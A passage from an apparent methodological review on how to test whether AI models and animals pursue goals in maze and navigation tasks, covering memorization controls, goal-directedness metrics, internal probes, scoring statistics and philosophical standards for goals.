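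New mazes have a similar weakness. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) runs a version of Tolman's shortcut test in newly designed environments, each with a shortcut that isn't on the route shown to the model. The model can't have memorized the layout, but it may have read that taking a shortcut is the impressive answer in this kind of experiment. Experimenters can guard against this by including mazes in which the tempting shortcut is a dead end.

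Renaming goes further by removing familiar words. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every object, action and relation name with a random string. Gemini's total fell from 245 to 231 and GPT-5's from 205 to 152. In its written reasoning, Gemini never identified four of the eight puzzles, but it still consistently identified the other four from their structure. For example, it recognized a grid with things to push as the game Sokoban.

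Recognizing the original puzzle does not seem to have helped Gemini much. Adding up the results by puzzle shows that, after renaming, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the four puzzles it recognized (from 104 to 97) and seven fewer in the four it did not (from 141 to 134). If recalling the original puzzle had made up for the lost names, the drop should have been smaller in the recognized puzzles. However, the model may have recognized some puzzles without writing it down.

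A large drop after renaming is also hard to interpret. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the relations in a block puzzle while leaving its possible moves and shortest solutions unchanged. A language model produced valid plans 67.5% of the time with no renaming and 40.0% with everything renamed. The model never refused to try, but it produced more badly formed or impossible actions. They conclude that meaningless names make a problem harder to interpret. A loss of familiarity could also contribute, since block puzzles are among the most widely discussed in the field.

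Renaming an invented, unpublished puzzle as well would help separate these explanations. Suppose renaming lowers success by 20 points in that puzzle and by 27 points in the block puzzle. Familiarity with the block puzzle would then explain at most about seven points of the drop, provided the new names make both puzzles equally hard to read.

Rotating or reflecting a maze changes the correct moves but not the difficulty, so a memorized sequence such as "up, up, left" no longer works. A model could still pass by recognizing the layout and transforming the remembered answer to match. If the original maze was unfamiliar, equal performance on both versions is no evidence against memorization, because the model had no memorized solution to reuse.

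### When the subject lacks the skill

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from *capability failure*, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation, as when an agent that memorized one route wanders at random from a new start. To tell the two apart, they compared whether an agent's trajectory in a grid was better explained by the agent heading for some square, with occasional errors, or by it reacting in a fixed way to whatever lay directly ahead.

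The calculation gave trajectories toward the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and aimless ones 0.07. However, the researchers generated the trajectories from simple rules, so these results do not show that the method works on trained networks. The method also cannot distinguish planning from lookup, because a stored table with the right move for every square would get the same high score.

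Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure ability directly. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Flexible goal pursuit is something different, because a model could make full use of a lookup table. Their formula is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

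The random score comes from acting at random. The full-use score is what the model would get if it fully applied the skills it showed when each was tested separately. A result of 1 means the model used all its measured ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A result above 1 means the experimenter underestimated its ability.

In their simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, so it needs several. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They calculate the full-use score as follows:

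1. Take the true block heights from a run of the tower task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those in the estimation test.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 centimeters tall, and the model's estimates are 1.2 centimeters too high or too low equally often. It confuses the two shorter blocks only when the 6 comes out as 7.2 and the 8 as 6.8, which happens one time in four. Its tower is then 15 centimeters tall instead of 17:

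- Full-use score: ¾ × 17 + ¼ × 15 = 16.5
- Random score: (17 + 15 + 14) / 3 = 15.33

If the model's actual towers average 16 centimeters, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15.33) / (16.5 − 15.33) = 0.57. The towers average one centimeter less than the best possible height. Half of that shortfall comes from imprecise measurement and half from the model not using its full ability.

### What Everitt and colleagues found

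The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most did not use their full ability, especially when a task involved measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

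This score can differ greatly from success on the task. In one task, the models had to work out how to divide blocks into two towers of similar height and then build them despite random disturbances. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes, but about as many as expected from their separate skills.

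Longer inputs were not the main reason the models did worse on the larger tasks. To test the effect of length, the researchers led the Gemini models through the component tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task on their own. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but it remained well below the level predicted from its skills.

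The method depends on the component tests bringing out everything the model can do. If a model also stops measuring early in those tests, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. A model that doesn't know how to combine its skills would also seem not to have tried. Training may have given the models a competing aim, such as keeping answers short. The results leave out reasoning models, the kind that did best on Corrêa and colleagues' puzzles, because they often made up the environment's replies.

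The same calculation would work for a detour test. Suppose a model notices a closed door in 90% of trials, finds the other route in 80% when asked for it directly, and follows a written route correctly in 95%. If these skills succeed or fail independently, the model should take the detour in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 68% of trials. A model that takes it in 65% is close to the limit of its ability. If it takes the detour in only 30%, it has skills it isn't using, and persistence with the practiced route becomes a plausible explanation.

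### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used behavioral controls and also examined the model's internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, a text picture of a grid showing walls, the model's position and a goal, and asked for one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open rooms to dense mazes. The model attempted each grid ten times.

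The model saw the whole grid at every step, which kept poor memory from looking like the lack of a goal. In a version that hid cells until the agent came near them, the model ran into walls and returned to known dead ends. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also returned to dead ends.

The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell as the grids became larger and denser. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated and transposed each grid, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the success rate (p-values from 0.31 to 0.95) or the share of correct moves (0.18 to 0.84). These results are evidence against a bias toward particular directions, but they provide little evidence about memorization because the grids were newly generated.

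They also tested the model with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. It nevertheless reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how keys open doors and stressed picking up the key first. Running the same grids without those instructions would separate the two explanations.

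In a third design, a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, and the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. The key may have attracted the model, but the model might also have favored that path without it. The researchers ran a matching grid without the key but did not report how often the model took the same path there. The success rate was only about four percentage points lower with the key (71.4%) than without it (75.5%).

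### Decoding the model's map

Arghal and colleagues used *probes* to find out what the model represented about each grid. A probe is a small, separate network trained to predict a fact from another network's internal activity. The researchers recorded the model's activity just before it began to reason. Given this activity and a cell's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the cell was a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. The predictions for all the cells together formed a map.

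The probe labeled about 70% of cells correctly, though it decoded walls poorly. It nearly always marked the true goal but often marked neighboring cells too. Its single best guess for the agent or the goal was off by less than two steps on average, even in the largest grids.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. For example, if the map places the goal too far to the left, a mistaken step to the left makes sense. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from inaccurate representations of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

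Other results in the paper weaken this conclusion. The decoded map predicted the model's behavior less well than the real grid did. Of all moves, 82.5% were right on the decoded map, compared with 86.9% on the real grid. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid, from 61% of the time in the largest grids to 87% in the smallest. Some of the map's errors therefore probably come from the probe rather than the model.

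An inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance. To estimate how many, an experimenter could shift the agent and the goal on the real grid by the same distances as in the decoded map, but in random directions, and count again. The decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did when the researchers accepted several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but accepting more positions makes any move more likely to count as right.

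An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal had moved. Replacing the activity in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in every layer always did. The information that guides the choice may be spread over many layers, and the activity they decoded may have little effect on the choice.

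A poor decoded map does not prove that a model lacks the information. After the model had reasoned about its next move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, but probes for planned actions predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42% before reasoning. The model may have needed less of the map once it had chosen a move.

Training also affects what a probe can find. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on grids. A model that learned from random walks developed a map-like representation, while models trained to produce shortest paths kept relying on the directions in their input. This fits the taxi experiments, where the model trained on random walks recovered best from forced turns, although its routes still implied impossible streets.

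### A checklist of controls

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Put the goal and its usual cue in different places | Mistaking cue-following for pursuit of the goal |
| Run a simple program that ignores the goal on the same trials | Counting accidental arrivals as pursuit |
| Keep only trials in which rival goals require different first moves | Counting successes that every explanation predicts |
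| Inspect the exact input that the network receives | Mistaking an invisible object for an unwanted one |
| Train several networks with different random seeds | Blaming the training method for one network's quirk |
| Generate new mazes | Rewarding recall of published answers |
| Include shortcuts that lead nowhere | Rewarding knowledge of how such experiments usually turn out |
| Rename an invented task as well as a familiar one | Mistaking trouble with strange names for lost memory |
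| Rotate and reflect the maze | Missing a memorized sequence of moves or a bias toward one direction |
| Test each component skill separately and predict the combined score | Mistaking weak ability for the lack of a goal |
| Run the component tests in one long conversation | Mistaking trouble with long inputs for unused ability |
| Compare decoded maps with maps that contain random errors of the same size | Explaining mistakes by beliefs that the model may not have |
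| Change the decoded activity and see whether the choice changes | Assuming that the model uses whatever a probe can read |

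## Scoring the probe trials

The same run can count as a success under one scoring rule and a failure under another, so the experimenter should write down the rule before seeing any results.

### What counts as a choice

Researchers who used the sunburst maze disagreed about how far a rat had to go down a path before it counted as a choice, since a rat may look briefly into a path without choosing it. Duvelle and Grieves report that Dawson counted a choice once a rat was 0.3 meters into a path of 1.83 meters, because he thought the original rule, which required a run to the end, was too difficult. Kendler and Gasser required half the path, and Ritchie required 80% of it. For a model that moves one step at a time, the natural rule is to count its first move out of the junction where the routes divide.

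The experimenter must also decide whether to score the subject's first choice or whether it eventually reaches the goal. In Muir and Taube's version of the maze, which had eight paths, one rat made seven wrong choices before it took the shortcut. Scoring by arrival would count this as a success. A subject that tries the eight paths in random order without repeating any will always find the shortcut, and has a 62.5% chance of finding it within five tries.

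A generous time limit has the same effect. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on trips between far corners of a simulated apartment, with up to 5,000 actions per trip. An agent acting at random arrived 38% of the time and their trained agent 71%, so the trained agent closed only about half the gap between random movement and a perfect score. Random movement never succeeded in their two point mazes, where the limits were 1,000 and 5,000 simulator steps, so the success rates there need no correction for chance.

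Arrival is still worth recording because it separates a subject that chose badly and recovered from one that got lost. But an agent can pass through the goal on its way elsewhere, as the CoinRun agents sometimes did with the coin. Researchers who test robots on spoken or written directions therefore keep two scores, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). One counts runs that stop within a set distance of the goal, typically three meters, and the other counts runs that come that close at any time.

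### Chance levels and repeated probes

To estimate chance in the sunburst maze, Duvelle and Grieves used a computer to randomly assign each experiment's choices to paths 1,000 times. They measured how many standard deviations the real count was above the random average. In the original experiment, the random counts averaged 4.4 rats per path with a standard deviation of 2.0, so nine rats on one path were enough to pass their threshold of 1.96 standard deviations for classifying experiments.

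By chance, nine or more rats will take a path specified in advance about 3% of the time. The probability that at least one of the 12 paths will draw that many is roughly 30%. Chance may therefore explain some of the six experiments in which subjects favored a path with no special feature. It does not explain the original shortcut result, because the experimenters had specified that path beforehand and 19 rats took it, which is about seven standard deviations above the average.

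This calculation assumes that an uninformed subject is equally likely to take any path, but untrained rats already favored the paths beside the training route. A conditioned model may have similar biases. To measure them, the experimenter can request an unrelated goal in the same maze and record how often the model takes the critical path.

An animal can meet a closed passage for the first time only once, but a model with fixed weights can be tested repeatedly as if for the first time, provided that nothing carries over between probes. The experimenter has to switch off training during the test and, for a language model, start a new conversation for each probe so that the input does not contain earlier ones. If some learning is unavoidable, the experimenter should score the first probe separately.

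### Success, path length and the gap

The *success rate* is the share of trials that end at the goal. *Excess path length* is the length p of the route taken minus the length ℓ of the shortest open route. It has a clear meaning only for trials that reach the goal, so an agent that gives up in every hard maze can look very efficient.

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends a combined measure called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

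SPL = (1/M) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

M is the number of trials, and Sᵢ is 1 if trial i succeeded and 0 if it failed. Because the score combines success and route length, it doesn't show whether an agent lost points by failing or by taking long routes. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats an example in which an agent that takes the shortest route in half the trials and fails in the rest scores 0.5, as does an agent that always arrives by a route twice as long as necessary.

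Kong and colleagues report both success rate and SPL for random trips through their large point maze. A method called HILP succeeded 47% of the time with an SPL of 0.45, and one called LeWM succeeded 45% of the time with an SPL of 0.14. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful trips, which was 0.96 for HILP and 0.31 for LeWM. HILP follows a learned policy, while LeWM plans through a learned model of the dynamics, so an efficient route is not a reliable sign of planning.

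*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL does not penalize an agent for turning in place, because it counts only distance traveled. SPL also does not penalize bumping into a closed door. In the block trial of the example maze, an agent that tries A, fails and then takes the detour uses five actions but travels only four steps. Its SPL is a perfect 1 by distance and 0.8 by actions. A mistake also lowers SPL less on a long route. Two wasted steps reduce SPL to 0.67 when the shortest route has four steps, and to 0.91 when it has 20.

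The *generalization gap* is the success rate on trained cases minus the success rate on held-out ones. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows why this gap matters. Agents that always met the same sequence of game levels became competent at the first several, but testing them with the levels in random order revealed that they had learned almost nothing general.

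A small gap is harder to interpret. A model has no gap if it does badly on everything, or if it has so many training cases that every test case resembles one of them. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 training levels were enough to close the gap in simple grid worlds, while more varied games needed over 10,000. It notes that with so many levels, the agent may have met similar ones before. A large gap can mean only that the detour is longer than the usual route. To check this, the experimenter can train another network with the detour as its usual route and compare the two networks' success rates on the detour.

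### Scoring against simulated rivals

None of these measures identifies a mechanism. For that, the experimenter can simulate the rivals, such as a habit, a successor representation and a planner, and calculate how well each predicts the subject's choices:

1. Give the simulated rival the same training as the subject.
2. Move it along the subject's actual route, so that at every step it has had the same experience.
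3. Convert the values it assigns to the available moves into probabilities.
4. Take the logarithm of the probability of the move that the subject made, and add up these logarithms over all the moves.

The usual conversion in step 3 is the *softmax* rule:

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

V(a) is the value of move a, the sum covers every available move b, and β sets how consistently the rival picks the highest-valued move. The total from step 4 is the *log-likelihood*. The *likelihood ratio* of two rivals is how many times more probable the observed choices are under the first than under the second, and its logarithm is the first rival's total minus the second's.

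### The Tartarus maze

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, built the Tartarus maze to compare rats, people and simulated agents on the same task. The maze was a raised floor two meters square, made of 100 removable tiles, with a hidden goal that stayed in the same place relative to a black curtain. Nine rats learned to reach the goal from anywhere on the complete floor, and received chocolate milk after waiting there for five seconds. Eighteen people learned the same task in virtual reality for money, with fog that hid everything except the neighboring tiles and the black wall.

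The researchers then removed tiles to create gaps that blocked the direct route. They used 25 layouts in sequence, with ten trials on each from different starting places and 45 seconds per trial. Old gaps closed as new ones opened, so a layout could require a detour, offer a shortcut, or both.

Three simulated agents faced the same sequence. One used Q-learning, one used a successor representation, and one was a planner that noted which neighboring tiles were present as it moved and searched its map for the shortest route. All three began with the correct values for the complete floor. For each person and each rat, the researchers chose the settings that made each agent's predictions most accurate.

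| | People | Rats |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio, successor representation over planner | 538.2 | 225.2 |
| Log-likelihood ratio, successor representation over Q-learning | 1,911.1 | 842.0 |
| Trials that the successor representation predicted best | 70% | 60% |

The successor representation was the best of the three models for both species. The totals are large because they cover so many choices. Spread over the 18 people's 4,500 trials, 538.2 comes to 0.12 per trial, a likelihood ratio of about 1.13 to 1, so the model's predictions were only slightly better on average. Its advantage over the planner was also consistent across individuals, which is better evidence than the size of the total.

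De Cothi and colleagues then let the agents choose their own routes, running each agent 100 times with each individual's settings. On the last five trials of a layout, people and the planner reached the goal about equally often. Over the whole experiment, however, people's routes were closer to those of the successor representation, so comparing only success rates would have matched people with the planner instead.

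The exception was the first five trials of a new layout, when people's routes were closer to the planner's. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people plan at first and later fall back on stored predictions, which take less effort. But later starting places on each layout also required more roundabout routes, which could explain the change instead of practice. Shuffling the order of the starting places would separate the two explanations.

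A competing model can also score poorly because of a detail unrelated to planning. The simulated planner always planned the shortest route, whereas rats spend time near edges and may prefer routes that feel safe. De Cothi and colleagues think this may be why all three agents predicted rats' behavior less well than people's.

### A better fit can still be a poor fit

Suppose a planner that occasionally slips takes the short detour with probability 0.9. A rival that cannot tell three open paths apart takes it with probability 1/3. A conditioned model takes the detour on 15 of 20 independent probes. The likelihood ratio is

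(0.9¹⁵ × 0.1⁵) / ((1/3)¹⁵ × (2/3)⁵) ≈ 224

The results are 224 times as probable under the planner as under the rival, but the planner is still not a good explanation of them. It should take the detour in about 18 of 20 trials, and the model took it in 15. The planner would take it 15 times or fewer in only about 4% of such tests. *Goodness-of-fit statistics for approximate Bayesian computation* (2016) warns that comparing models with each other doesn't reveal when all of them fit badly.

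The next candidate is a mixture, in which the model behaves like the planner on 74% of probes and like the rival on the rest, and so takes the detour 75% of the time. The results are about six times as probable under this mixture as under the planner alone. However, the experimenter adjusted the mixture's proportion to fit the data, and an adjustable number always improves the fit. A common correction, the Bayesian information criterion, applies a penalty for each adjustable number equal to the natural logarithm of the number of observations. On this scale, the mixture improves the fit by 3.7 and the penalty is 3.0, so 20 probes barely favor it.

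A planner that errs at random on one trial in four would fit the totals exactly as well as the mixture, but the paths chosen on error trials could distinguish them. If the other process in the mixture is a habit, its errors should go to the path that most resembles the practiced route, while random errors should be spread over all the wrong paths.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend running the best-fitting model on its own to check whether it reproduces the behavior. In their example, a model that only repeated recent choices fitted a reward-learning agent better than a model that responded to wins and losses. When run alone, the repeating model could not switch after the good option turned bad. It had scored well because the fitting procedure kept supplying the agent's real previous choices. The same thing can happen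 in a maze, where the rule "keep going" predicts most steps along a corridor. Scoring the forks separately keeps those easy steps from outweighing the few that matter.

Wilson and Collins also advise simulating data from each competing model and checking whether the analysis identifies the model that generated it. In the small case above, 20 probes would almost always be enough for a correct identification. With five probes, the comparison would misidentify the planner as the rival about 8% of the time, and the rival as the planner about 5% of the time.

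### Networks and mazes as separate samples

The ratio of 224 to 1 also holds only if the 20 probes are independent. A network that always takes its most probable action will make the same choice in the same maze every time, so 20 runs in that maze amount to one observation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term *pseudoreplication* for the mistake of counting such runs as separate observations.

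Partial dependence is more common. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much it inflates a sample:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per maze, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same maze. If the 20 probes were five runs in each of four mazes and ρ was 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the 20 probes would provide about as much information as seven independent ones. As a rough correction, dividing the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by 3 reduces the ratio from 224:1 to about 6:1.

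The claim being tested determines what the experimenter should repeat. To support a claim about one released language model, the experimenter has to test it on many mazes but doesn't need many networks. Rewording a maze or sampling another answer adds little evidence, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a question, its paraphrases and all their answers as one unit. The usual statistical corrections for such groups become unreliable below about 50 groups, according to *GYROval*. New mazes are easy to generate, so 50 mazes is a reasonable minimum.

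A claim about a training method needs many networks, each trained from a different random seed. If five out of five networks take the detour, a standard 95% interval for the probability that the next one will do so runs from 57% to 100%. With 50 out of 50, the interval starts at 93%, as *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) calculates. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases. *Position* (2024) found that it needed more than 100 seeds per task to get trustworthy confidence intervals, but it was ranking algorithms by average score. Detecting a large difference in first choices may take far fewer.

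In one workable design, the experimenter trains ten or more networks and tests each on the same 50 mazes. The experimenter records each network's first choice in each maze, then repeatedly draws networks and mazes at random, with replacement, and recalculates the success rate. The spread of these rates reflects chance variation among both networks and mazes. To compare two training methods, the experimenter can use the same mazes for both and analyze the differences maze by maze.

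Results should include every network's score as well as the average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends summarizing runs by the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme runs from distorting a comparison of algorithms. But if 16 of 20 networks always take the detour and four never do, the interquartile mean is 100%, which hides the four networks that learned something else.

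## What a pattern of results says about having goals

A probe trial can show that a model headed for B when the passage to A was closed. Whether the model had the goal of reaching G depends on what it takes to have a goal, and researchers disagree about that. The same model with the same results can have goals by one of the four main standards but not by another.

### Knowing the effect and wanting it

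In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they had proposed for animals five years earlier. Under this standard, an action counts as goal-directed only if experiments show that it depends on a belief about what the action will cause and a desire for that result. Dolan and Dayan match each part with a test. Contingency degradation tests the belief, and outcome devaluation tests whether the desire still influences the animal's choice.

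Heyes and Dickinson explain why the tests have to be unnatural. Evolution fits behavior to an animal's usual surroundings, so even behavior with no belief or desire behind it will look rational there. Training fits a model to its training tasks in much the same way.

In one example, a pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. The experimenters then changed the rule so that pecking at the signal canceled the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing, until the pecking died out. With no pecks to cancel it, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A pigeon that pecked to get food should have stopped for good once it found that holding back worked, but getting food this way revived the pecking. An experimenter could run this *omission test* on a model by making the trained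 action cancel the requested outcome and including the results of earlier attempts in the model's input.

To meet Dickinson's criteria, a model that reaches moved goals must also change its choice when an action stops producing the outcome and when the outcome loses its value. Outcome-matched lookup fails because it repeats the recorded action regardless of what that action now does. The successor representation is harder to classify. Its stored predictions arguably serve as beliefs, and the current value of each place as a desire. The beliefs can be out of date, for example after a distant passage closes, but the criteria do not require beliefs to be correct. A system can therefore meet the criteria without being a planner.

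Even a process that resembles lookup may play a part in goal-directed action. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that simple associations can account for decisions that people usually explain by beliefs and desires. In one type of account, thinking of a goal brings to mind the action that obtained it before. In another, the agent starts with a possible response and considers its outcome.

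### Goals as a way to predict behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that attributing goals to a system is justified if it helps us predict what the system will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, sees which one holds cheese and moves to one of them. The measurement has three steps:

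1. Simulate a range of agents that pursue the cheese with different degrees of consistency but are otherwise as random as possible. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness. For a single choice, these agents follow the softmax rule, and β sets their consistency.
2. Find the simulated agent that best predicts the real mouse.
3. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

For a single choice among n actions, the formula is

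MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where π_β is the simulated agent's policy and E is the average over the real mouse's choices. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best simulated agent does so too. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

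By this standard, success on trained tasks already counts as evidence of a goal. A lookup table that always reaches the requested place scores as high as a planner that does. Probe trials show how far the prediction "it will do what gets it to G" holds beyond the trained tasks. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behavior only in the situations measured. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from those that merely predict behavior well in one setting.

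The formula can give a misleading result when a route is blocked. In the example maze, lookup keeps trying the closed passage to A when asked for G. Suppose that going to B would reliably lead to G. The formula allows negative values of β, which represent agents that avoid the goal, and a model of an agent that always avoids G would predict lookup's choice perfectly. Lookup would therefore score 0.69, the same as a planner that goes to B. MacDermott and colleagues point out this property and describe a variant that gives worse-than-random behavior a negative score. Lookup then scores −0.69 and the planner 0.69, so this variant is the right one for probe trials.

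They also computed the best policies for a windy grid with a cliff, widening the goal from one square to four. The score for pursuing the goal fell as the goal widened, because more policies would reach a larger goal by accident. Experimenters will therefore learn more from goals that are hard to reach by chance.

### Acting differently when the effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

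They illustrate the definition with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, that probability falls to 0.30, while choosing left finds the cheese with probability 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change should now choose left.

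Swapping the effects of two actions directly tests this definition, as long as the subject can learn about the swap before it chooses.

Most policies trained by reinforcement learning do not meet the definition, because they stay fixed unless someone retrains them. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy. They treat a thermostat the same way. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat.

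A language model with fixed weights is a borderline case. If it reads that two controls have swapped effects and changes its moves, it has responded to the new effects, but one could also say it has applied the same policy to a new input. Which description fits depends on whether the text about the swap counts as part of the situation or as information about how the world works. Kenton and colleagues accept that their classification depends on which variables the researcher chooses to include. For probe trials, it makes more sense to treat the text as information about the world, since otherwise no model with fixed weights could pass.

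### A representation inside the system

On another view, a goal must be a state inside the system that helps to cause its actions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, connect this view with theories in which a person's reason for acting is also a cause of the action. By this standard, the experimenter would need evidence from inside the model as well as probe results. For example, altering a decoded goal location might change the model's next move. Arghal and colleagues examined their model's internal activity partly for this reason.

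Behavior can still support conclusions about an agent's internal workings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to generalize to a wide enough range of tasks must encode a model of its environment in its policy. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and it does not show that the agent uses this model to plan.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal need not be fully represented inside the system. They think a mouse that learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow could still be searching for cheese, because its surroundings partly determine its goal. They also cite an experiment in which mouse brain cells tracked progress through a task, which suggests that mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

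To test whether goals leave a recognizable trace in a network, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. They conclude that the same goal can take many forms inside a network. The experiment is weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which use a model's activity during a task rather than its weights.

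### Could a very large table pass?

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one was intelligent. His example is a machine whose programmers did all the thinking in advance by listing every sensible conversation of a limited length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line.

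Block's argument was about intelligence, but it also applies to goals. The example maze has eight passages, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to leave them open or closed. It also has eight places, which form 56 pairs of a start and a different goal. A table with 256 × 56 = 14,336 entries could therefore hold the best first move for every case, or record that no route exists. A system that looked up each move in this table could pass every closed-passage test in this maze without working out a route.

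*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. An experimenter studying goals can likewise look for behavior that reveals a lookup table by testing cases the table is unlikely to cover.

The number of such cases grows quickly with each street closure. The Manhattan street network in the taxi experiment has about 21 million pairs of a position and a destination, and a typical route has about 40 steps. An experimenter could close one street on the usual route and another on the best detour, which gives about 40 × 40 = 1,600 cases for each pair, or more than 30 billion in total. Every further closure multiplies the number by about 40, so with five closures a table would need roughly 2 quadrillion entries. If a model of ordinary size chose correctly on a random sample of these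 cases, it would almost certainly be working out the routes from more compact knowledge. Block's point still holds in principle, but an experimenter can make the table too large to be a realistic explanation.

Block also warns against demanding that other minds work like ours. He imagines Martians who behave just like people but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. By the same reasoning, a model does not lack goals merely because it does not search one move at a time.

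### Planning that took place during training

More realistically, the training process may have done the planning and stored the results in the model, as partly happened with the imitator that Lawson and colleagues trained on generated goals. Whether such a policy has goals depends on the standard. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the training process is the agent and the policy is not. For Dennett, the policy has goals if assuming that it does predicts its behavior well. Dickinson's criteria require the policy to respond to changes in the effects of its actions and in the value of those effects, which it can do only if training prepared responses to those changes.

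Closing one door in a maze may not show whether a policy is planning or recalling, because training might have covered each door being closed on its own. The experimenter needs changes that training did not cover, such as several doors closed at once, or a one-way door when all the doors in training worked both ways.

Training can also teach a network a procedure instead of a set of answers. A network trained on thousands of different mazes, each with its own list of open passages, may learn to work out a route from the list. It would then be a planner, even though it learned to plan by imitation. Testing it in larger mazes can help tell the two apart, but a failure would be ambiguous, because the network might have memorized answers for small mazes or might have a real search procedure that can't look far enough ahead.

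### Imitating someone else's goal

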